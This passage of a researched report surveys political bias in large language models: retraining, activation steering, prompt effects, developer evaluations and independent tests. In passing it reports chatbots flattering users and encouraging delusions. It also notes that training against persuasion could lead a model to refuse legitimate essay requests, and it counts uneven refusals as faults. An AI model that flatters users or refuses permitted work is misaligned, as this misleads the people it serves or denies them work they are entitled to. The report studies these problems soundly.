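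Anthropic's test provides evidence of carry-over, although it resembles the researchers' own helpfulness test. The policy test, which differs more, has the model choose between pairs of American policy proposals. It then places the model on an axis with simulated politicians, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Donald Trump at 9.7. The retrained model moved towards the centre but was still clearly on the left, level with Claude Opus 4.7.

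The training also affected how the model traded off human lives in a test of hypothetical choices. The value it implicitly gave to people of various political orientations typically differed from the value it gave to moderates by a factor of about 28 before training and about 5 afterwards. Since none of the training was about such choices, it seems to have changed much more than the style of the model's political answers.

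Of these experiments, this one gives the strongest evidence that retraining can make a model more balanced and that the effect carries over to other tests. But it used only one fairly small model and conversations with a single question, and the tests don't measure whether the answers are true. Rewarding the model for arguing how good or bad anything is could encourage it to build strong cases from weak evidence.

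The definition of balance also has a weakness. If Gemini's right-wing answers were more extreme than its left-wing ones, the midpoint would be to the right of centre. Phan and colleagues tested four models as possible writers of the paired answers and found that more than half of GPT-5.5's pairs were barely distinguishable. Gemini's pairs were usable 98 per cent of the time, but a pair counted as usable if its two answers differed enough, even if they were not equally far from the centre. The researchers also acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue may not be the consensus position.

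### How activation steering works

Activation steering leaves the trained model as it is and changes its signals while it runs. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that it passes on to the next. In the simplest version of the method, researchers:

1. collect opposed statements, such as arguments for and against redistributing wealth
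2. run them through the model and record the activations at one or more layers
3. average the activations for the left-wing statements and for the right-wing statements, and subtract one average from the other
4. add a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model writes, to push it left, or subtract it, to push it right.

If h is the model's activation at some point in an answer, steering it to the right gives

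v = average(left) − average(right)

new h = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the push.

In an invented example with only two numbers per activation, left-wing statements average (3, 1) and right-wing statements average (1, 1). The difference is v = (2, 0), so the two sides differ only in the first number. If an activation is (3, 4) and α is 0.5, steering moves it to (2, 4). The first number is now halfway between the two averages, and the second is unchanged.

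If another answer was already balanced, at (2, 4), the same push moves it to (1, 4), as far right as the average right-wing statement. A fixed push that centres one answer can therefore slant another. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the political direction can overlap with others, so steering may also change things unrelated to politics.

### Steering results in several languages

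*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* used this averaging method after a broader survey of seven open models, which took the Political Compass Test in 14 languages with 11 wordings of the prompt. Larger models usually scored further towards the libertarian left, and English answers tended to be among the furthest in that direction. Turkish and Slovenian answers were often closer to the centre or further right.

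They then steered one of the seven, Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts. They trained a simple classifier for each of the model's attention heads (the components that carry information between words) to tell the two kinds of text apart. The best classifier was right 90 per cent of the time. They steered the 256 most informative heads, a quarter of the total.

In English, the average score moved in the intended direction under every wording, whether they steered the model towards liberal or conservative answers. Directions calculated from English texts also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. But in some languages the model stopped giving usable answers to many of the test's 62 propositions. These are the average numbers of unusable answers at a medium strength:

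| Language | Before steering | Steered towards conservative | Steered towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

When more than half the answers are missing, as in Turkish, a score based on the rest is a poor measure of the model's politics. A developer who checked only English would have missed this problem. The study also did not test moving the model to the centre. Because the model's starting position varies by language, an adjustment that centred its English answers could easily be wrong for its Turkish ones.

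In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) tried to steer a Mistral model and a DeepSeek model, each with about 7 billion parameters, towards neutrality in English, Urdu and Punjabi. They rewrote Political Compass statements as opposed pairs and trained a classifier at each of five layers to separate the two sides. They used each classifier's weights as a steering direction. They then compared steering at a single layer with an ensemble that combined the directions from all five layers and gave more weight to the better classifiers.

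In English, the ensemble version reduced measured lean on social questions by about 50 per cent, and by up to 60 per cent, but its effect on economic questions was below 5 per cent. Single-layer steering reduced economic lean by up to about 30 per cent and did little for social questions. Increasing the steering strength beyond the best setting made both versions less effective.

In Urdu, the Mistral model's economic score fell from 2.5 to 0.0 and its social score from 1.23 to 0.5. DeepSeek's economic score rose from −1.0 to 0.0 and its social score from −1.23 to 0.2, slightly past the centre. The two models started on opposite sides, so the researchers had to steer them in opposite directions. This limits steering as a practical remedy, because developers need a trustworthy measure of a model's lean before they know which way to steer it.

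The measures in this study were weak. To calculate the percentage reductions, Nadeem and colleagues counted political keywords, such as "inequality" and "redistribute" for the economic left and "free market" and "competition" for the right. The score was the difference between the two counts divided by their total. The sentence "competition in the free market has increased inequality" scores as right-leaning because it contains two right-wing terms and one left-wing term, although it criticises markets. An answer with no keywords counts as perfectly neutral. The Urdu scores came from a better measure, a program that judged agreement with each statement, but the statements were from the same questionnaire the researchers had used to build the steering directions. Neither measure shows whether the effect carries over to ordinary requests.

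The quality check was just as narrow. An answer lost points if it was very short or very long, repeated too many words, or contained no grammatical sentence, so a fluent but false answer could get full marks. Even by this measure, quality fell on economic questions in Punjabi, and the Mistral model's answers got worse under the ensemble.

A follow-up addressed two of these problems, the differences between languages and the fixed push. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, mapped the activations for each language onto those for English before steering. They also calculated a direction from biased to neutral answers, rather than from one side to the other, and varied the strength of the push with the model's uncertainty:

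strength = maximum strength × (1 − uncertainty)

Uncertainty is 0 when the model is sure of its next word and 1 when every option is equally likely. Before steering, the average stance was −1.5 in Arabic and 1.2 in Amharic, on a scale from −10 to 10, so one fixed adjustment couldn't have centred both. After steering, the averages for most languages were close to zero, and the results varied less between languages than with the earlier ensemble.

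This comes closer to a method for centring a model, but it assumes that a confident answer is a biased one. A model can also be confident because the answer is a well-established fact, and the method would then make its strongest correction where there is least reason for one. The researchers acknowledge that confidence may not track ideological certainty. They tested the effect only on the Political Compass Test, using 7-billion-parameter models and automated quality checks.

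Wider research on steering suggests more caution. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric. For example, steering towards one behaviour might strengthen a second, while steering towards the second might weaken the first. The researchers could often predict these effects, so a developer could check for them before using a political steering direction. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a direction can work on some inputs but weaken, fail or even reverse on others. A model could therefore score near zero on average even if steering failed or backfired on some inputs.

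### How far instructions can move a model

The easiest way to change a model's answers is to change the prompt. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) studied how far models adapt their politics to the text they are given. They wrote 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom. One asks whether the state should stop using taxes to subsidise art, and another whether all voluntary sports should be legal, however violent. They put the questions to each model under left-wing and right-wing prompts and compared the answers, but did not measure how far either set of answers was from the centre.

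Telling a model in its system prompt to answer as a left-wing or right-wing consultant barely changed most models' answers, including those of GPT-4.1. Adding detailed positions on nine subjects, such as immigration and gun control, made little further difference. The exceptions were Google's small Gemma 2 and two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which shifted on both economic and personal questions.

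Examples worked better. When the user's message included four political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers, most models shifted noticeably, mainly on economic questions. The shift grew as the number of examples rose from one to nine. In the retraining experiments, models also seemed to learn more from worked answers than from loosely related political text.

The researchers then reversed the test questions, so that "yes" meant less freedom. Most models now shifted even further, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Only Gemma 2 and the GPT-5 models behaved consistently. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the other models had seen similar questionnaires during training. The examples may instead have changed how readily the models said "yes" to any question. Either way, if a study asks every question in only one direction, an effect of the question format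 could look like a political shift.

A final experiment mixed both versions of the questions and used six languages. GPT-5 mini and nano shifted on both kinds of question in every language. Most of the other models shifted only a little, mainly on personal freedom, and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English. The paper concludes that newer frontier models adapt reliably, but this conclusion rests heavily on GPT-5 mini and nano, two small models that one company released in August 2025. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, although Bernardelle and colleagues found that the largest models they tested moved furthest when they adopted different personas.

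*LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, associates models' adaptability with personalised echo chambers. A model that readily follows an instruction to be balanced may just as readily follow a user's partisan examples, so a developer's neutral setting might stop working during a long political conversation.

Bianchi and colleagues tested only partisan prompts, so their results can't show whether telling a model to be neutral works. The Polarization Research Lab found that an instruction to be neutral reduced the slant readers perceived. When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions to Claude Opus 4.7, balance between paired subjects rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, while helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent. Many answers that had been fully helpful became only partly helpful, so some of the gain in balance may have come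 from hedging.

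## Developers' tests of their own models

Most of the retraining and steering experiments used small open models. The companies that run the leading chatbots test much larger ones and, unlike outsiders, can for example test a model before its release or sample real conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported that newer models do better than older ones.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's October 2025 test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from American party platforms and cultural disputes, such as those over gender roles. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. One neutral question is "Are young moms happy?" The charged conservative version asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse.

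OpenAI wrote a reference answer to each question to illustrate what it considers objective. GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, then checked the models' answers for the five forms of bias on OpenAI's list. It scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The grading was so strict that even the reference answers scored above zero.

Among the older models, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. OpenAI reported that its two GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than earlier models, which would mean roughly 0.075 if compared with GPT-4o or 0.097 if compared with o3. The GPT-5 models improved on all five forms of bias. When OpenAI's models showed bias, they usually stated opinions as their own, covered only one side or amplified the user's language. They rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user's view.

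All the models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and did worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced their objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The difference could reflect a left lean in the models, or OpenAI may have worded the liberal questions more provocatively.

The overall score doesn't measure the direction of bias, so the 30 per cent fall doesn't show that the models lean less to the left. In an invented example, 10 of a model's 100 answers are biased, five towards each side. The next version gives seven biased answers out of 100, all towards the left. If each biased answer scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average falls from 0.10 to 0.07, a 30 per cent improvement, even though the model has gone from no net lean to favouring the left.

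Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objected that OpenAI never defines bias and instead targets certain behaviours. OpenAI calls its list of these behaviours an operational definition, and specific behaviours are easier to check than a general idea of fairness. But the list doesn't count one-sided coverage as bias if the user asked for one side, so a model could write a strong essay for one party and a weak one for the other and still score well.

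### The 0.01 per cent estimate

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations. It estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all answers show signs of political bias. "All answers" includes recipes, homework and computer code, and OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. If every biased answer is about politics, then

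biased share of political answers = biased share of all answers / political share of all answers

If 2 per cent of ChatGPT's answers were political, the estimate would mean that up to one in 200 political answers showed bias.

OpenAI didn't publish what share of conversations were political with its estimate, but Anthropic has published figures for Claude. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 5.75 per cent of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent touched on politics on Election Day. The table applies these shares to OpenAI's estimate.

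| Political share of traffic | Source of the share | Highest biased share of political answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51% | Claude, elections and voting only | 2.0% |
| 2% | Invented example | 0.5% |
| 5.75% | Claude, politics broadly defined | 0.17% |
| 10% | Claude on Election Day | 0.1% |

These figures are rough, because Anthropic counted conversations while OpenAI counted answers, and their products have different users. But the highest is only 2 per cent. In the replication of the Washington Post's test, by contrast, 34 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers without a system prompt gave only left-leaning arguments.

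The denominator can't account for such a large gap. GPT-5.5 is a later model, but the difference in questions probably explains more of the gap. Many political conversations are about things like registration deadlines, which leave little room for bias, while the Post asked about disputed policies. The two tests also define bias differently. Even OpenAI's reference answers score above zero, so it needed a cutoff for "signs" of bias, but it didn't give one.

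A very low overall rate can also hide bias in the answers that matter most. Anthropic found that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 per cent of American conversations. If a chatbot favoured one party in every such answer, its overall rate would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points. Such requests were much more common about lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, where voters may have few other sources of information.

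### Anthropic's paired requests

A model that argues better for one party than for the other could do well on OpenAI's test but should do badly on Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics. The requests cover nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and assessments of evidence. A model that defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and gives only bullet points for the other should get a low score for even-handedness.

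Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. It also recorded how often each model acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing views acknowledged | Refusals | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | At most 31% | At most 9% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% | Yes |
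| GPT-5 | 89% | At most 31% | At most 9% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four models as similarly even-handed. One percentage point represents about 14 pairs, and the company warns that results may vary when it repeats the test. Eleven days after publication, it corrected another figure, the share of Sonnet 4.5's responses that acknowledged opposing views, from 28 to 35 per cent.

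The comparison with GPT-5 is not quite fair. Anthropic used system prompts where they were publicly available, and Claude's included instructions to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini were tested without system prompts, though Gemini still came first. Anthropic says that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, so GPT-5 might have scored differently as deployed in ChatGPT.

To check the grading, Anthropic had other models grade a sample of the responses. In judging whether a pair of responses was even-handed, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 in 92 per cent of cases and with Opus 4.1 in 94 per cent. Human graders agreed in 85 per cent of cases in a similar exercise.

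Since most pairs pass, some of this agreement would occur by chance. If two graders each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random, they would agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

or 82 per cent of them. A rate of 92 per cent is still better than chance, but by less than it first appears. Nor does the lower human rate show that people are worse graders, because they may disagree about what is fair.

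The overall scores given by Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 correlated at 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing views and 0.82 for refusals. In the appendix to its report, Anthropic notes that the graders differed most over Llama 4's even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one side got a noticeably more persuasive answer, while Sonnet 4.5 marked them down. Llama's score of 66 per cent therefore depends more on the choice of grader than the other scores do.

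### Character training and system prompts

Anthropic tries to make Claude even-handed partly through what it calls character training. The company writes descriptions of desirable traits and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others, to bring Claude's answers closer to them. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. On abortion, gun control and similar subjects, Claude is supposed to explain different perspectives without taking a side.

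Another trait is to avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as propaganda. Anthropic's test, however, includes requests for persuasive political essays, and refusals count as faults. The word "unduly" allows a model to have this trait and still write such essays, but a model trained too strongly on it might refuse legitimate requests.

Anthropic published its test while under political pressure. Fortune (2025) noted that President Trump had signed an order in July against ideological AI in federal agencies, and that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. But Anthropic says it has trained Claude on such traits since early 2024, before either event. The pressure may have encouraged the company to publish its results, but it does not explain why the training began.

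Anthropic's other main tool is the system prompt. On its own platforms, the company uses the prompt to instruct Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Anthropic says this isn't foolproof but can make a substantial difference. Companies that build their own products on Claude don't have to follow these standards, so their users may get a model that leans more.

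Anthropic's 2025 results cover only the version of Claude with both character training and the system prompt, so they can't show how much each contributed.

### Meta's and Google's statements

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics, as 404 Media reported. The New Zealand news site interest.co.nz listed three improvements that Meta claimed:

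- Llama 4 refused to respond on debated topics about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for Llama 3.3.
- Unequal refusals made up less than 1 per cent of responses.
- Strong political lean appeared about as often as in Grok's answers and half as often as in Llama 3.3's.

Only the last of these is about lean in the answers themselves, and it is a comparison, so halving the rate could mean a fall from 40 per cent to 20 or from 2 per cent to 1. Fewer refusals may help users who want an answer, but they also give a model more opportunities to take a side. In Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, questioned why Meta would advertise a drop in refusals, since refusals help make a model usable for many people.

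Seven months later, Llama 4 had the lowest even-handedness score and the highest refusal rate in Anthropic's test. This doesn't prove Meta wrong, because the two companies tested different things. A model can refuse both sides equally often and still write better essays for one of them. But a customer who read only Meta's figures would have thought much better of Llama 4 than one who read only Anthropic's.

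Google's Gemini, by contrast, got its 97 per cent from a competitor with no reason to flatter it. Google objected that it couldn't reproduce the Washington Post's less favourable results, which is a reason to check the Post's method but doesn't establish how Gemini answers political questions.

### Results from 2026

Anthropic now includes the paired requests among the tests it reports in the system card for each new model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives scores measured without a system prompt. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent for even-handedness, compared with 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5, or about 23 failures in 1,350 pairs instead of about 69.

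Anthropic traced the improvement to requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. Refusals also fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent, which may account for some of the gain, because a model that refuses only one request in a pair is not treating the two sides equally. With the standard system prompt, Fable 5.1 was about as even-handed as other recent Claude models and was the most likely to acknowledge opposing views.

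Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99 per cent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run website and so a weak source. It did not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result on the Anthropic pages it checked.

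Anthropic warns that it routinely updates its evaluations and that scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards. The rise in these scores from 94 per cent in 2025 to 99 per cent in 2026 therefore may not reflect steady progress. Comparing two models within the same card is safer.

OpenAI's researchers told Axios in 2025 that they would publish more results in the coming months and that the public probably perceives more bias than they had found. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated shortly before the midterms, says that the company monitors its models for bias and is "a leader in political bias evaluations". It refers to the 2025 test but gives no new score.

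### How far the scores can be trusted

Developers change many things between versions, so OpenAI's 30 per cent fall cannot be attributed to any particular remedy. Nor can Anthropic's improvement between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, even though both models were tested without a system prompt.

A developer could isolate the effect of the prompt by running one model with and without it, and Anthropic's cards now report both versions. But Anthropic's own test may now be too easy to show whether a remedy works, because Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent without the prompt, leaving at most 1.7 points to gain. On Phan and colleagues' harder test, Anthropic's even-handedness instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's balance by 11.5 points. Testing character training would be more expensive, because it would require a second copy of the model, trained the same way but without the character training.

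A high score on Anthropic's test doesn't rule out lean either, as the Qwen model that Phan and colleagues retrained showed.

Developers also choose what to measure. OpenAI based its grading on its own published model specification and intended the evaluation to help it "test and train" its models. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed and then tests it for even-handedness. These are reasonable checks of whether a model behaves as intended, but a good result shows only that the model met the company's own standard. GPT-5 was among OpenAI's least biased models on OpenAI's test but came fifth of six on Anthropic's.

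Outside tests also disagree with each other, so they don't settle the matter. The Post found a strong left lean in GPT-5.5's short answers, while Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reported that GPT's texts on Swedish issues were mostly neutral.

Another concern is that models graded themselves. GPT-5 thinking was both a grader and one of the models tested in OpenAI's test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both roles in Anthropic's. Anthropic's results show little sign of simple favouritism, since Claude ranked two competitors above itself. A shared blind spot would be harder to detect, because a model that treats a progressive term as neutral may use it when writing and overlook it when grading. A grader from another company won't help if it has the same blind spot, which is plausible because most models lean the same way.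 Human graders from both political sides would be a better check.

Anthropic acknowledges many of these limits. It says that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures "might show quite different results". It also notes that its test focuses on American politics, weights all topics equally and covers only one short request at a time. It responds to doubts about self-grading mainly by citing the comparison with GPT-5, and it has released its requests and grading instructions so that others can repeat the test with a different grader. OpenAI published sample questions and a simplified version of its grading instructions, which are enough to imitate its method but not to reproduce its scores.

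If a whole test is published, developers can train their models on its questions, either deliberately or because the questions appear in data collected from the web. A model's score would then rise even if the model treated other political requests no more fairly. Evaluators could guard against this by keeping some pairs secret and replacing them regularly.

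## Independent tests of deployed chatbots

Outsiders have tested the leading chatbots too, and their results conflict even more than the developers' own.

### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models American political questions that researchers had written for an earlier study of how readers perceive chatbots' answers. The Post limited each answer to 30 words and left personalisation off. A reporter recorded whether each answer gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The shares in the table come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The last column is the left-only share minus the right-only share.

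| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides | Net lean to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% | 77 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | 63 points |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% | 47 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 points |

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Gab, a right-wing social media platform, advertises the "conservative principles" of its chatbot, Arya. But half of Arya's answers gave only the left's arguments.

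Mediaite called Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced" models. They had the same net lean, but only Gemini usually presented both sides. Grok took one side in 73 per cent of its answers, and its left-wing and right-wing answers largely cancelled out. On transgender rights, for example, it gave only right-leaning arguments, which match the public position of its owner, Elon Musk. The Decoder suspects that someone adjusted Grok's answers on particular topics.

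The published percentages are consistent with a test of 30 questions per model, in which each answer changes the score by about 3 points. Claude and Grok therefore differ by one left-only answer. If the questions were a random sample of political questions, the margin of error on Claude's 43 per cent would be about 18 points either way. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to be due to chance.

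Google told the Post that it designs Gemini to give balanced responses, and Anthropic said that it tests for bias before every launch. The replication gives some support to the companies' complaints about the test, described earlier. Without the Post's instructions, GPT-5.5 gave only the left's arguments far less often, though it still did so in about one answer in three.

The Decoder also objected that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a one-sided answer isn't always a fault. Gemini gave both sides even when asked whether the United States should conquer new territory by force. It was the only model to offer an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy.

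Forum AI's test of four chatbots, published in May 2026, had a different result for Grok. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left, while Grok's mostly favoured the right, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Nearly 36 per cent of all answers about elections contained a factual error, as did almost 52 per cent of Grok's.

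### Tests in Sweden and Denmark

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted the *IssueBench* method to Sweden's September 2026 election. They took 97 policy proposals from three popular websites that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, from policy briefs to Instagram captions, in neutral, positive and negative versions. That made 24,717 prompts for each of six models, or 148,302 in all.

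Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored each text from +2, if it gave only arguments for the proposal, to −2, if it gave only arguments against. A model's position on an issue is its average score across the neutral prompts. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for instance, Grok wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against. Its position was

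(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The researchers scored the parties on the same scale and averaged the gap between each model and each party over the 97 issues. The table shows two of the eight parties, the centre-left Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates. Its second and third columns count the issues on which at least half of a model's texts were neutral or wholly in favour.

| Model | Mostly neutral | Mostly wholly in favour | Distance from Social Democrats | Distance from Moderates |
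|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 1.48 | 1.60 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 1.45 | 1.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, though Grok was almost exactly as close to the Moderates. But after correction for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. "It is not possible to say that the models support any party," Bruinsma said in a Chalmers University of Technology press release.

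The models tended to support whatever the researchers proposed, which weakens the finding that most of them sit in the middle. A model that argues for left-wing and right-wing proposals alike will land near the centre whatever lean it has in ordinary use. No model wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both a third legal gender (+0.83) and the conservative demand to repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79). The wording of the prompts may have encouraged this, since the paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro".

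Under the distance measure, a model that is perfectly neutral on an issue is 1 point from a party that agrees with the proposal and 2 points from one that completely agrees. The party closest to a mostly neutral model like GPT may therefore simply be the one with the mildest positions.

The evidence about Grok is stronger, because its answers leaned conservative both when that meant opposing a proposal and when it meant supporting one. It opposed the third legal gender and supported repeal of the Act much more strongly than the others did (+1.92). It also favoured making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other five averaged about zero. Two people were due to check 540 of the automated labels but had not finished when the paper came out.

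The political centre also differs between Sweden and the United States, so a model that gave the same answers in both countries could count as centrist in Sweden and left-leaning in the United States. Bruinsma and colleagues note that every model was closer to the Democrats in the American version of this test, and suggest that Sweden's generally more left-leaning politics explains part of the difference in results.

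In February and March 2026, researchers in Denmark gave voter questionnaires to models from several developers, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The models placed at or left of the centre, near the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*.

The Danish team also built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the models which party each voter should choose. The models recommended three parties disproportionately often: the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first, though all three are established parties on the right. One of the favoured parties is also on the right, so this pattern isn't a simple left lean,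 and a test of the models' own positions would have missed it. The models may have more information about some parties than others, or may match voters to the parties with the most distinctive programmes.

### Tests repeated over time

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* looked for change by giving seven chatbots the Political Compass Test in late 2025, using Rozado's 2024 wording. It also used a Pew Research Center quiz that sorts Americans into political types. The researchers opened a new chat window for each question, collected three answers and used the most common one. If a chatbot declined to choose, they pressed it up to five times.

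The mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left. Only Grok had moved noticeably to the right, but Pew's quiz placed it among "establishment liberals". Arya scored as the most conservative model on both tests, although it gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 per cent of the questions.

Few studies have tested whether changing a chatbot's sources reduces its lean, but Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, provides some evidence. It runs on the search engine Perplexity and cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet it scored left of centre on both tests. This shows that citing conservative sources doesn't guarantee conservative answers, but it is a poor trial of the remedy because many of the cited articles had little to do with the question.

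Cen, Ilyas and colleagues at MIT and Stanford wrote 573 questions about the election for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). They asked each question in 22 ways, some of which opened with a statement such as "I am a Democrat", and put most of these to 12 models nearly every day from July to November 2024. The study covered 16 million responses (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*).

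To track changes, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far it was from that model's average answer. Several models changed abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. An update to GPT-4o explains the October change, but the researchers could not explain the other two. The 3 September change affected both Claude and GPT models, even though the team was using fixed, dated versions of at least two of the Claude models. The team switched to a different Perplexity model the same day, so a change in the team's own software may have caused the shift.

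This method detects change but not its political direction. For example, after 3 September Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more likely to open with an apology when it declined to predict the vote, a change that favours nobody. The study also found that the models associated Trump with words such as "divisive" and "corrupt", and Kamala Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". Some of these associations may reflect the candidates' reputations in the press, and the study did not turn them into a left–right score.

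All the models changed their answers to some extent when the user mentioned a party or an ethnic group. Gemini models changed theirs most, followed by Claude and then GPT. Cen told Kulp that a chatbot might do better to start with a fairly generic answer and add detail as the conversation continues.

### Why a test of the model can miss what users see

Cen's team and Bruinsma's both sent their questions through an API, an interface that lets a program query a model directly. This method is cheap and quick, but it bypasses much of the product. In an app or on a website, the company adds its own system prompt and may also add web search, safety filters, stored facts about the user, and a router that decides which model answers. Cen's team would have preferred to test the apps or websites, but decided against it because the number of questions was limited and because they would have had to open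 new accounts every day to keep earlier chats from influencing later answers.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared API and website behaviour on a non-political problem, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and encourage delusions. They held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half on ChatGPT's website. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference, with more harmful behaviour on the website. Researchers therefore can't estimate website behaviour by adjusting API results by a fixed amount.

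The API also changed without notice. When another project tested GPT-5 in August 2025, harmful behaviours outnumbered good ones by about ten to one. In October, with the same API and the same 14 opening prompts, good behaviours well outnumbered harmful ones.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared how seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini performed through the API and on the website, using nine standard tests. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On a test of social stereotypes, GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.3 through the API (92.8 to 91.5 per cent) but lower on the website (90.8 to 93.9 per cent). Adding publicly circulated system prompts barely narrowed the gaps, although those prompts may have been incomplete or out of date.

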